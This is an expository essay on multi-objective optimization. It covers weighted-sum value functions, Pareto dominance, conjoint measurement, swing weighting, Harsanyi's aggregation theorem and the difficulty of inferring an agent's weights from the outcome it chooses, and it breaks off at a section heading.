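# Value functions with several goals: when the best compromise is best for no single goal, and what one observed outcome shows about an agent's priorities

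## Worlds, goals and weights: the terms and an example

Multi-objective optimization is the mathematical study of choices that have to serve several goals at once. Engineers use it to weigh drag against noise in an aircraft, or the price of a machine against the cost of running it. Emmerich and Deutz (2014), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, give the example of a traveller who wants a trip between two countries to be fast, cheap and convenient, but "probably cannot have it all". They consider an option that is best on every count to be the exception. The traveller usually settles for a compromise, which may well be neither the fastest trip nor the cheapest.

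That makes it hard to work out what the traveller wanted by watching what she does. Suppose she takes a train that is slower than the plane and more expensive than the bus. The train may be the right choice for someone who cares about both speed and money, but an observer who tests one goal at a time will miss this. The observer will reject speed, because a traveller who cared only about speed would have flown, and then reject saving money, because one who cared only about that would have taken the bus. The observer might then conclude that she wanted something else entirely or that she chose badly.

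### The terms

A *world* is one complete outcome that an agent could bring about. For the traveller, a world is a whole trip, including its duration and price. (In technical papers, a world is also called an "alternative", a "solution" or a "design".) The *feasible set* contains all the worlds that the agent could have brought about. A free, instant trip is imaginable but isn't in the traveller's feasible set. What an agent does depends on this set as much as on what the agent wants. If the train is cancelled, the same traveller with the same wants does something different.

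A *goal* is one thing the agent wants more of, and a *score* measures how much of it a world contains. The papers use "objective" or "criterion" for a goal, and many of them minimise costs instead of maximising scores. The two are equivalent because, as Emmerich and Deutz note, maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative. A lower fare, for example, counts as a higher score on thrift.

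When worlds are scored on several goals, the agent needs a way to choose between a world that is better on one goal and a world that is better on another. A *value function* is a rule that turns a world's scores on all goals into one number, and the agent picks the world with the highest number. The simplest such rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a *weight* and adds up the results. Only the ratios between the weights matter. Weights of 200 and 100 lead to the same choice as weights of 2 and 1, because multiplying every weight by 100 multiplies every world's total by 100. For convenience, most authors scale the weights to add up to 1. A weighted sum with at least two positive weights is a *mixture of goals*. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between two worlds is using a *lottery*, not a mixture of goals.

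Some comparisons don't need weights. If one trip is faster and cheaper than another, and no less convenient, nobody who cares about those three things has a reason to take the other. One world *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A world is *dominated* if some feasible world dominates it. The undominated worlds form the *frontier*, also called the Pareto front. An agent at a world on the frontier can get more of one goal only by giving up some of another.

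In symbols, let X be the feasible set, x a world in it, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x) the scores of x on the n goals, and w₁, …, wₙ the weights, none of them negative and at least one positive. The weighted sum is

V(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

and the agent picks an x in X for which V(x) is greatest. A world y dominates x if

fₖ(y) ≥ fₖ(x) for every goal k, and fₖ(y) > fₖ(x) for at least one.

The frontier is the set of all x in X that no y in X dominates.

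Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, takes this definition from the economist T. C. Koopmans, except that Ehrgott minimises. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a textbook chapter for engineers, instead counts one design as dominating another only if it is superior on all objectives. The two definitions differ only when there are ties. A world with scores (7, 6) dominates a world with scores (7, 5) on Koopmans's definition but not on the chapter's, so the chapter's definition can leave a world on the frontier even when an agent could do better on one goal without doing worse on any other.

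### Five worlds

Take an agent with two goals, A and B, and five feasible worlds. The scores are arbitrary numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

| World | Score on A | Score on B | Value with equal weights (½ and ½) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| R | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| S | 3 | 7.5 | 5.25 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

P is the best world for A and Q is the best world for B. An agent that cared only about A would bring about P despite its zero on B, and an agent that cared only about B would bring about Q despite its zero on A. If the feasible set contained a world with scores (10, 10), it would dominate all five and no compromise would be needed. Engineers call this combination of the best available scores the utopia point, and usually no feasible world reaches it. The exception is when the goals depend on separate things that the agent can adjust independently,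 since the agent can then achieve the best score on each goal without affecting the other. The chapter on engineering design describes such cases as rare.

R dominates T, with two more points on each goal. Whatever the weights are, R's total exceeds T's by 2w₁ + 2w₂, so no agent with these goals that knows its options would choose T while R is available. Balance alone doesn't make a world a sensible choice. T looks like a compromise because its scores are middling on both goals and more evenly balanced than those of P, Q or S.

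The other four worlds form the frontier. In the order P, R, S, Q, the score on A falls at every step (10, 7, 3, 0) while the score on B rises (0, 6, 7.5, 10), so none of the four dominates another. T doesn't dominate any of them either, because P, S and Q each beat it on one goal and R beats it on both.

If the agent weights A and B equally, R gets ½ × 7 + ½ × 6 = 6.5, the highest value in the table. As with the traveller's train, the best choice for the mixture is not the best for either goal: R comes second on A (behind P) and third on B (behind Q and S). Someone who sees R and considers each goal separately would conclude that the agent wanted neither A nor B.

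This happens only with some weights. With a weight of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, P scores 9 and R only 6.9, so even an agent that has both goals brings about the world that is best for A alone. S is also on the frontier, and with equal weights it scores higher than P and Q, but no weights put it first.

### Where the ideas come from

The idea of an undominated outcome comes from economics, where it first applied to several people rather than several goals. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth considered two parties, such as Robinson Crusoe and Friday bargaining over wages and labour, whose interests depend on two quantities that they have agreed to change only by mutual consent. He looked for the arrangements from which no small step benefits both parties, so that if one gains the other loses, and he called the line of such points the contract curve. At a point on this curve, the two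 parties' "lines of indifference" (the directions in which a party neither gains nor loses) coincide, and the parties prefer to move in opposite directions. Edgeworth also saw that the curve does not determine which point they will settle on. Crusoe and Friday both want some settlement on the curve, but their interests conflict all the way along it, and it takes competition or some ethical motive to fix a point.

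For larger numbers of parties, Edgeworth wrote down a sum of the same form as the weighted sum above, in which each party's utility has its own multiplier. But he used the multipliers only as a device of calculation and then eliminated them from the equations, and they did not represent anyone's priorities.

The idea is named after Vilfredo Pareto and usually dated to 1906 or 1896, but *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013) shows that he developed it in several steps. In a first attempt in 1894, he added up different people's satisfactions, converted into quantities of one good. His fellow economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that such satisfactions cannot be added. Pareto revised the argument at once, restated it more clearly in his *Cours* of 1896–97, and reached his final criterion in 1902, in a quarrel with the mathematician Gaetano Scorza. In the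 passage that people now cite, from the *Manual* of 1906, he wrote that the members of a community enjoy the maximum of "ophelimity" (his word for the power of a thing to satisfy someone's desire) when every small move away from their position benefits some of them and harms others.

Mornati also describes a 1913 paper in which Pareto, now writing as a sociologist, did use weights, and these express what somebody cares about and how much. Each person attaches a positive number to the gains and losses of every member of society, himself included. A humanitarian might give a high weight to criminals and a very low one to their victims. The government then applies its own weights to these private assessments, with an aim such as the prosperity of the community.

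Around 1950, economists and mathematicians began applying the idea to goals instead of persons. Koopmans, studying production in 1951, called a combination of outputs "efficient" if no other possible combination gave at least as much of every commodity and more of some. In the same year, the mathematicians Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker wrote about maximising several functions at once, which seems to be the earliest mention of that problem in mathematics, according to Ehrgott. None of the three referred to Pareto. The phrase "Pareto 'optimum'" appeared in 1950 in a book about the distribution of income by the economist I. M. D. Little, and the first articles Ehrgott could find using the term in mathematical journals date from 1970. As a result, the same idea has several names, including "efficient", "noninferior", "nondominated", "admissible" and "Pareto optimal".

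Weights are harder to justify between people than between one agent's goals. The economist Pareto wanted to avoid adding up two people's satisfactions because he had no common measure for them, and anyone who proposes weights for them has to explain what entitles them to set those weights. A single agent with two goals needs no one else's authority, because if it chooses between P and Q at all, it has in effect decided how much of A is worth how much of B. The difficulty is then for the observer, who sees the choice but not the weights.

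### From weights to a world, and back

These definitions lead to two tasks. The first is to work out which world the agent will bring about, given the feasible set and the agent's weights. This takes a minute of arithmetic with five worlds and can be a hard computation with a very large feasible set, but the question and the test for a right answer are clear.

The second task, called the *inverse problem*, is the reverse of the first. An observer sees the world that an agent brought about and tries to recover the weights, or even the goals. *Multiobjective Optimization* seems to suggest that this is possible, since it says that in selecting one design from several, "we have indirectly chosen a single objective", although that objective may be difficult to write down beforehand. If every choice implies a value function, an observer should be able to infer the function from the choice.

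The five worlds show that this is too hopeful, at least for weighted sums. R is the best world for a whole range of weights and not just for equal ones, so someone who sees R learns roughly how the agent weighs A against B and no more. Someone who sees S can find no weights that fit. (The chapter itself warns that weighted sums can miss parts of the frontier.)

The observer also has to know what else the agent could have done. If R is removed from the table, the agent with equal weights brings about S, which has a value of 5.25 against 5 for P and Q. An observer who wrongly believes that R was still available will find no weights that explain S, even though the agent maximised ½A + ½B over the worlds it could bring about.

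## Combining several goals into one value function

The agent in the five-world example multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It could instead multiply the two scores together, or judge each world by its worse score alone, and still end up with one number per world. So the first question is which preferences a sum can represent. Economists and psychologists studied this question in the early 1960s under the name *conjoint measurement*.

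### When a sum is enough

Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that, for a finite number of worlds, a value function exists as long as the agent can compare any two worlds and its comparisons are transitive (if it likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, it likes x at least as much as z). But many other functions then fit equally well. For example, squaring every value in the last column of the five-world table does not change the order of the worlds. A value function of this kind gives the agent's ranking, but not how much better one world is than another.

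The additive form is more specific:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

Here vₖ(x) is the value of world x's score on goal k, considered alone. In the five worlds, this value equals the score. It can also be a curved function of the score. For example, vₖ may rise more and more slowly as a flat gets bigger, because the hundredth square metre adds less value than the twentieth.

An agent's preferences fit this form only if they satisfy *mutual preferential independence*. This means that when two worlds have the same scores on some goals, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared scores are. A sum requires this because if two worlds have the same score on goal 3, the term w₃v₃ adds the same amount to both totals and can't change which total is larger.

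Bouyssou and Pirlot use the example of a consultant choosing an office. He wants a short commute, many clients nearby, good services, floor space and a low rent, and he wants each of these whatever the others are like. Full independence also requires that the trade-offs he accepts between some goals don't depend on the others. If he would accept five more minutes of commuting to have eight percentage points more of his clients nearby, he has to accept the same trade-off in a small office and in a large one. The condition would fail if he would hold more meetings in a large office and so cared more about having clients nearby there, even if he still wanted each of the five things regardless of the others.

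A meal with wine breaks the condition outright. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. The first preference requires

v(beef) + v(red) > v(beef) + v(white),

so red has to be worth more than white. The second requires white to be worth more than red. No numbers do both. Someone who likes variety has the same problem with pizza and steak: after pizza today, steak is better tomorrow, and after steak today, pizza is better.

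According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many authors blame such failures on a poor choice of goals. If the diner's list includes variety as a separate goal, the sum may match the diner's preferences again. This is sensible advice for someone analysing her own decision, but it is riskier for an observer, who could explain almost any puzzling choice by adding a goal afterwards.

With three or more goals, independence is also sufficient, given some technical conditions. At least three of the goals must matter to the agent. Scores must be fine-grained enough that adjusting one of them can make the agent exactly indifferent between two worlds. And a series of equally valuable steps must eventually reach any score, however good. Debreu proved a theorem of this kind in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), and Raiffa and Keeney brought the approach into decision analysis in *Decision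 Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975).

Two goals, as in the five worlds, are the harder case because independence then means only that more of A is better whatever the score on B, and vice versa. This is too weak to guarantee a sum. Suppose an agent values a world at A + B plus a bonus equal to the smaller of the two scores. It always prefers more of either goal. It is indifferent between (3, 3) and (7, 1), which are both worth 9, and between (7, 0) and (2, 3), which are both worth 7. If its preferences had an additive form, we could write these two ties as equations and add them. The terms for 7 on A and 3 on B would cancel, leaving a tie between (3, 0) and (2, 1). But the agent values these at 3 and 4, so no additive form fits its preferences, however we transform each score.

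The *Thomsen condition* is the extra requirement that rules this agent out. Under this condition, if (a, b) ties with (a′, b′), and (a′, b″) ties with (a″, b), then (a, b″) must tie with (a″, b′). Debreu relied on a geometric result about three families of parallel lines, which G. Thomsen had first proved under stronger assumptions.

### Building the scales

When the conditions hold, the agent's preferences determine each weighted term wₖvₖ except for a common unit and a zero point for each goal. A fixed step on one goal serves as the unit for measuring the term for another.

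For example, the consultant considers an office with a 20-minute commute and 70% of his clients nearby. He says that having 78% nearby would make up for a 25-minute commute. If he starts instead from a 20-minute commute and 78%, and needs 88% to make up for the same increase, then going from 70% to 78% is worth as much to him as going from 78% to 88%, because each makes up for the same five extra minutes. The second gain takes ten percentage points and the first takes eight, so his value curve for client access flattens as access rises. Further questions extend the curve in both directions.

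This takes many questions, many of them about offices that don't exist. Rankings of a few actual worlds are much less informative. Bouyssou and Pirlot rank six worlds that combine three levels of one goal with two levels of another. Even with the complete ranking, the middle level of the first goal could lie a third or two thirds of the way in value from the worst level to the best.

### What a weight means

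Now suppose the agent in the five-world example weighs A and B in the ratio 4:3. Each point of A adds 4 to the total and each point of B adds 3, so losing three points of A and gaining four points of B leaves the total unchanged. The weight ratio is a *trade-off rate*, and it depends on the units used to measure A and B.

If A is measured in units a tenth the size, every score on A becomes ten times as large, so P now has 100 and R has 70. The worlds are the same and the agent wants the same things. Each new unit is worth a tenth of an old one, so the ratio of the weight on A to the weight on the other goal has to change from 4:3 to 0.4:3, or 4:30. Scaled to add up to 1, the weight on A falls from 4/7, about 0.57, to 4/34, about 0.12. Someone who read these weights as degrees of concern would think that A had gone from the agent's main goal to a minor one. But the agent still chooses R, which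 scored 46 to P's 40 before and now, with weights of 4 and 30, scores 460 to P's 400. If the agent kept the old weights with the new units, it would prefer P, which would score 4 × 100 = 400, to R, which would score 4 × 70 + 3 × 6 = 298.

Ranges matter for the same reason. Analysts often rescale each goal so that the worst available score counts as 0 and the best as 1. Each goal's weight is then the value of going from its worst score to its best. With all five worlds available, both goals run from 0 to 10 and the ratio stays at 4:3. If P drops out, the best available score on A is 7, so the full range of A is worth seven tenths of what it was and the ratio becomes 2.8:3. A now has the smaller weight, although the agent would still trade three points of A for four of B.

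This is why Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a "critical mistake" to find weights by asking whether one attribute is more important than another. A traveller who says that safety is more important than money hasn't said how much safety or how much money she means. She may still refuse to pay a thousand euros to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk.

### Swing weighting

*Swing weighting* is a way of asking for weights that builds the range into the question. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, tried it on buyers who had to choose among three cars:

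| Car | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance (0–10) | Style (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accord | $23,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| Saturn | $23,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Cavalier | $22,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

The steps are as follows, with invented answers from one buyer.

1. Imagine a car with the worst value in every column: $23,100, 22 miles per gallon, 5 for performance and 4 for style.
2. Choose the one column you would most like to raise to its best value. The buyer picks performance, from 5 to 8, and this swing gets 100 points.
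3. Rate the other swings against it. The buyer gives 60 points to style going from 4 to 7, 30 to four more miles per gallon, and 10 to saving $200.
4. Divide by the total, 200. The weights are 0.5 for performance, 0.3 for style, 0.15 for fuel economy and 0.05 for price.
5. Rescale each column from 0 to 1, multiply by the weights and add.

The Accord is worst on price but best on everything else, so it scores 0.95, compared with 0.16 for the Saturn and 0.05 for the Cavalier. The low weight on price means that this buyer considers $200 a small sum next to three points of performance. She may still be careful with money. If value is linear in money, the weights imply that she would pay $2,000, ten times as much, for those three points. An analyst can check her answers by asking whether she would.

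### People adjust too little

If people understood weights as trade-off rates, they would lower the weight of a goal when its range shrank. Experiments find that they adjust it less than the theory requires. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and found this with both methods they tested. On their index, 0 means that the weights did not change and 1 means that they changed as much as the theory requires. Monat gives their average as 0.34.

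How people are asked for weights makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, by Fischer (1995), describes two experiments that compared three methods. Weights from direct questions about importance did not respond to the range as they should. In Monat's summary, Fischer's index was 0.12 for those questions, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for questions about explicit trade-offs. So people do better when they have to compare one specific change with another, though they still fall short.

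Monat uses the same cars, at lower prices that are still $100 apart, to show the harm this can do. A buyer thinking of car prices that vary by $8,000 gives price a weight of 0.7 and each of the other columns 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 10 that covers only the three cars, the Cavalier gets 10 points for price because it is $200 cheaper than the Accord. It wins with 7.0, against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord. Correcting every weight for its range cuts the weight on price to 0.18, and the Accord wins easily. With a correction of 0.62 on the index, the Cavalier still wins narrowly, by 5.07 to 4.94.

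Monat's remedy is to let people state importance and to fix the scales instead, so that price runs from what they would call terrible to what they would call excellent. In his experiment with 42 students and staff, this method ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn for none of them, whereas swing weighting did so for six. He counts those six as errors. But the Saturn costs $100 more for one extra mile per gallon and one point of style, so preferring to keep the $100 is not obviously a mistake. His weights also still depend on a range. The participants' "terrible" prices ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so two people who gave price the same weight could have had very different trade-off rates. Von Nitzsch and Weber had also tried weights based on people's intuitive ranges and found them no better, although Monat replies that they never asked for the extremes he uses.

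An agent's statement about what matters to it is weak evidence of how much of one goal it would give up to get more of another.

### Harsanyi's theorem

So far the case for adding has concerned choices between outcomes that are certain. Another argument, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, starts from lotteries. He wanted to know how the good of a society depends on the good of its members, so his argument is about people rather than goals. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with three premises.

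1. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. That is, we can give each world a number, its *utility*, so that a lottery ranks higher when the probability-weighted average of its utilities is higher.
2. Each person's own ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

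The overall utility of a world is therefore a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant that does not affect choices.

The five-world example can illustrate the idea of the proof. If the scores on A and B are the utilities of two people, a fair coin toss between P (10, 0) and Q (0, 10) gives each person an expected utility of 5. Both people are therefore indifferent between the coin toss and a further world, (5, 5), that gives each of them 5 for certain. By the third premise, the coin toss and this world are then equally good overall. By the first premise, the overall utility of the coin toss is the average of the overall utilities of P and Q, so the overall utility of (5, 5) must equal that average too.

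The same reasoning works for any worlds and any odds. Whenever one world's individual utilities are an average of those of other worlds, its overall utility must be the same average of their overall utilities. Only a linear function always meets this condition, and a linear function of several utilities is a weighted sum. A product doesn't meet it, because it gives (5, 5) a value of 25 and the coin toss an average value of 0.

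This proof also applies to a single agent with several goals, because it doesn't require the rankings to belong to different people. Suppose the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, both overall and for each goal separately, and never prefers a lottery that is worse for every goal. Then its value function is a weighted sum of the goals' utility functions.

The third premise is the one to question. Compare the coin toss between P and Q with a coin toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0). Each person has an even chance of 10 in both, so the theorem makes them equally good. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the second, which never leaves one person with everything and the other with nothing, and Greaves mentions the intrinsic value of equality as a principled reason to reject the premise. An agent with two goals might lean the other way. If A and B are two research projects and the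 agent badly needs one of them to succeed, it will prefer the toss between P and Q, in which one always does. (The theorem also takes for granted that all the rankings use the same probabilities, which people with different beliefs don't.)

### What Harsanyi's weights signify

Harsanyi believed that his theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected, mainly because the utilities in the theorem are numbers constructed to reproduce rankings of lotteries, and nothing shows that they measure well-being.

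Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. In a world where one person has a well-being of 16 and the other 0, the utilities add up to 4. They also add up to 4 in a world where both people have a well-being of 4. The sum in the theorem therefore ranks the two worlds as equally good, although the first contains twice as much well-being. On this reading, the sum favours the worse off, so it isn't utilitarian.

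Harsanyi answered that anyone who used these utilities for every decision, but refused to call them welfare, was engaged in a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but that the objection was less damaging than his critics believed. She argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" didn't refer to one particular numerical scale, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise using lotteries, and the dispute is largely about words. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen overlooked, but he still finds their defence of Harsanyi normatively inadequate. Greaves seems right about the history of the word, but her argument doesn't help someone who has an independent measure of well-being and finds that it differs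 from Harsanyi's scale.

The other complaint, which Greaves accepts, is about the weights themselves. Expected utility theory leaves the unit of each person's scale open, just as nothing fixed the unit of A. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten and divide that person's weight by ten, every ranking stays the same. We can therefore choose units that make all the weights equal to 1 and write the result as a plain sum, but this doesn't show that everyone counts equally. Showing that requires a separate standard for comparing one person's gain with another's. Weymark's earlier article, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, accordingly describes Harsanyi's results as axioms for "weighted utilitarian" rules.

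A single agent's preferences determine how many points of B it would give up for one point of A. But saying that the agent cares more about A than about B also requires a standard for comparing the two goals, which its choices alone don't provide.

### Other ways to combine goals

With a weighted sum, the agent will accept any loss on one goal for a large enough gain on another, at a constant rate. Engineers call this full compensation. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, contrasts it with forms that allow less compensation. The table applies three alternatives to the five worlds, treating the two goals equally in every column except the last.

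| World | Scores (A, B) | Weighted sum (½ and ½) | Product | Worst shortfall from 10 | Rank with priority to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10, 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| R | 7, 6 | 6.5 | 42 | 4 | 2 |
| S | 3, 7.5 | 5.25 | 22.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Q | 0, 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| T | 5, 4 | 4.5 | 20 | 6 | 3 |

R ranks first under the sum, the product and the worst-shortfall rule, so an observer who sees R can't tell which of the three the agent uses.

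The *product form* multiplies the scores, each raised to a power that acts as its weight: V = A^α × B^(1−α). A gain on one goal can make up for a loss on the other, but the lower a goal's score, the larger the gain needed to make up for losing a point of it. With equal powers, one more point of B is worth about 1.2 points of A at R, where A is plentiful, and only 0.4 at S, where A is scarce. A zero on either goal makes V zero whatever the other score is, which is why P and Q rank last. When all scores are positive, the logarithm of the product is a sum, and taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the worlds, so Bouyssou and Pirlot treat products and sums as the same model of riskless choice. The two can still rank lotteries differently, as the coin toss between P and Q showed. Another weakness of the product form is that moving the zero point of A can reverse the ranking. Changing the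 unit of A can't, because it multiplies every product by the same factor.

The *worst-shortfall rule* (in the papers, the weighted Tchebycheff form) measures how far each score falls below a reference point, here the utopia point (10, 10). It multiplies each shortfall by a weight and picks the world whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. R falls short by 3 on A and 4 on B, so its largest shortfall is 4. Improving only the goal with the smaller weighted shortfall does not change the result. A world with scores (9, 6) would dominate R but tie with it, so Frommann adds a very small weighted sum to the rule to break such ties. Ignoring these gains also violates independence, because the agent is indifferent between 7 and 9 on A when B is 6 but prefers 9 when B is 9. A weight here sets how heavily a shortfall counts and is not a trade-off rate. Both this rule and the product form can select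 some undominated worlds that no weighted sum selects.

*Strict priority*, or lexicographic order, lets no gain on a lower goal compensate for a loss on a higher one. A firm that puts safety above everything takes the safest option, however small the gain in safety and however large the loss of profit, and considers profit only to break ties. No finite weight on safety can reproduce this when scores vary continuously, because a large enough difference in profit will outweigh a small enough difference in safety. Over a short list of worlds, a weighted sum can easily reproduce it. If A has more than twice the weight of B, the weighted sum ranks the five worlds P, R, T, S, Q, exactly as strict priority to A does. An agent that would never trade A for B and one that would do so at a rate of three to one therefore rank these worlds identically, and an observer who sees the complete ranking still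 can't tell them apart.

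## When the best world for a mixture is best for none of its goals

The winner of the Tour de France is the rider with the lowest total time over all the stages, and he doesn't have to win any of them. Chris Froome won in 2017 without winning a stage. If each stage is a goal and a faster time is a higher score, the overall result is a weighted sum with equal weights, apart from a few seconds of bonuses and penalties. Someone who considered only the stage winners in 2017 would have missed the rider with the highest sum.

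In the five-world example, R is in the same position when A and B have equal weights: it wins overall but tops neither goal.

### When an agent has to compromise

Suppose one world, x\*, has the top score on every goal. No other world x scores higher on any goal, so its weighted sum of scores, V(x), can't exceed V(x\*). If all the weights are positive, the two sums are equal only when x matches x\* on every goal. The agent therefore picks x\*, or a world with identical scores, whatever those weights are.

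So if an agent maximises a mixture with positive weights on all its goals, and the world it picks scores below the maximum on at least one goal, then no feasible world reaches the maximum on every goal. In that sense, the goals conflict. R scores below the maximum on both goals, and no world in the table scores (10, 10).

An agent with conflicting goals may still not compromise. With a weight of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, P is worth 7 and R is worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.7. The agent therefore brings about P and gets nothing for B, even though B has almost a third of the weight.

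To find the weights that do lead to R, let w be the weight on A and 1 − w the weight on B. Moving from P to R loses three points of A and gains six points of B, which is worthwhile if 6(1 − w) > 3w, or w < 2/3. Moving from Q to R loses four points of B and gains seven points of A, which is worthwhile if 7w > 4(1 − w), or w > 4/11. So the agent compromises when the weight on A is between 4/11 (about 0.36) and 2/3.

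When each of two goals has a single best world, some weights lead to a compromise if and only if another feasible world lies above the straight line between those two worlds. In the example, the two scores add up to 10 everywhere on the line from P to Q. R's scores add up to 13, so R lies above the line.

The proof has two parts. If a world lies above the line, some weights make P and Q equally good. With those weights, the world above the line is better than both, so the agent picks neither. If no world lies above the line, every world is at best as good as some point on the line between P and Q. The value of that point is an average of the values of P and Q, so the better of the two is at least as good as any other world, whatever the weights.

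### The shape of the frontier

Now suppose an agent divides ten hours between two projects, A and B. If every hour spent on a project adds one point to that project's score, the frontier is the straight line a + b = 10, where a and b are the two scores.

Suppose instead that returns diminish, so that h hours on a project produce a score of √(10h). Ten hours still produce 10 points, but the first five produce 7.1. A score of a then takes a²/10 hours and a score of b takes b²/10 hours. These add up to ten hours, so a² + b² = 100, and the frontier is a quarter circle. Both frontiers have the same ends as the five-world example, (10, 0) and (0, 10).

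On the straight line, b = 10 − a, so the value is

wa + (1 − w)(10 − a) = 10(1 − w) + (2w − 1)a.

If w is above ½, more time on A is always better, so the agent spends all ten hours on A. If w is below ½, it spends them all on B. At exactly ½, a drops out of the formula and all divisions of the hours are equally good.

For the quarter circle, we can use an identity that holds for any a and b:

(wa + (1 − w)b)² + (wb − (1 − w)a)² = (w² + (1 − w)²)(a² + b²)

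The first term on the left is the square of the agent's value. On the quarter circle the right-hand side doesn't depend on which world the agent picks, because a² + b² is always 100. The value is therefore greatest when the second term on the left is zero, which happens when

a/b = w/(1 − w).

For example, an agent that weights A and B in the ratio 4:3 picks (8, 6). For any w between 0 and 1, a/b is neither zero nor infinite, so every mixture leads to a compromise.

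| Weight on A | Straight line | Quarter circle | Five worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | (0, 10) | (1.1, 9.9) | Q (0, 10) |
| 0.3 | (0, 10) | (3.9, 9.2) | Q (0, 10) |
| 0.5 | any point | (7.1, 7.1) | R (7, 6) |
| 0.7 | (10, 0) | (9.2, 3.9) | P (10, 0) |
| 0.9 | (10, 0) | (9.9, 1.1) | P (10, 0) |

The agents in each row have the same goals and the same weights. Only their options differ.

The curved frontier always produces a compromise because the first points of B require giving up so little of A. An agent spending all ten hours on A can gain one point of B by moving six minutes to it, which loses only 0.05 points of A. That move isn't worthwhile if A has more than about twenty times the weight of B, but a smaller move loses even less A per point of B. Gaining a tenth of a point of B loses 0.0005 points of A, a ratio of 200 to 1. However small the weight on B, some move is small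 enough to be worthwhile.

The compromise can be too small to notice, though. With a weight of 0.99 on A, the agent scores about 9.9995 and 0.10. These scores would be recorded as (10, 0) if measured to the nearest whole number.

Emmerich and Deutz explain the difference geometrically. Worlds of equal value lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights, and the agent picks the point where the highest such line touches the frontier. On an outward curve, that point moves along the frontier as the weights change, but not evenly. On the quarter circle, raising the weight on A from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the point 11 degrees along the arc, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 moves it only 6. Frommann likewise found that changing the weights steadily did not spread the chosen designs evenly along an outward-curving frontier. If returns increase, so that each hour adds more than the last, the frontier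 bends inward and a weighted sum leads to one extreme or the other. Emmerich and Deutz therefore consider weighted sums problematic for anyone who doesn't know the frontier's shape in advance.

A different value function can produce a compromise even on the straight line. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, consider an agent that raises each goal's shortfall from its best available score to a power greater than one, and minimises the weighted sum of the results. With squared shortfalls and a weight of 0.7 on A, the agent picks (7, 3) on the straight line. With a weight of w on A, it picks the point where a/b = w/(1 − w), the same rule as for the weighted sum on the quarter circle. A compromise can therefore come from a curve in either the frontier or the value function, which makes it harder to infer the weights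 from the compromise.

### Goals that usually agree

The goals in these examples compete for the same ten hours. But the best world for a mixture can be best for none of its goals even when worlds that are good for one goal are usually good for the others.

Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, asks why the best tennis players serve fast but do not have the fastest serves, and why the richest people tend to be clever but are not the cleverest. One possible answer is that too much of a useful trait does harm, as when a very tall basketball player may be less agile. Lewis thinks such hidden trade-offs are common but doubts that they explain every case.

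Lewis illustrates a more general explanation with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If we treat people as worlds, wealth is a mixture of two goals with equal weights. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. Because there are so few of them, they are probably all close to average in conscientiousness. Lewis estimates that there would be around 500 people at three standard deviations. About one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, so we should expect about eleven such people among the 500. Each of the eleven has a total of at least 3 + 2 = 5, compared with 4 + 0 = 4 for a typical member of the most intelligent group. The richest person is therefore probably not the most intelligent and, by the same argument, probably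 not the most conscientious either.

When two scores are positively correlated, Lewis pictures the worlds as an elliptical cloud that narrows as the correlation gets stronger. The highest point on one axis still isn't the highest on the other. For example, if the correlation is 0.8 and the top score on each goal is 10, the best world for A is (10, 8), the best for B is (8, 10), and the best for equal weights is about (9.5, 9.5). This compromise is best for neither goal but is within about 5% of the top score on both. With no correlation, the edge of the cloud is the quarter circle again, and the compromise is 29% below the top score on each goal.

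So when the best world for a mixture is best for none of its goals, we can conclude only that no world is best for all of them. Across most worlds, more of A may still come with more of B. Lewis adds that there must be enough cases to fill in the edge of the cloud, and more when the correlation is stronger. In a small sample, one case may be best for every goal by chance.

### How poor the chosen world can look

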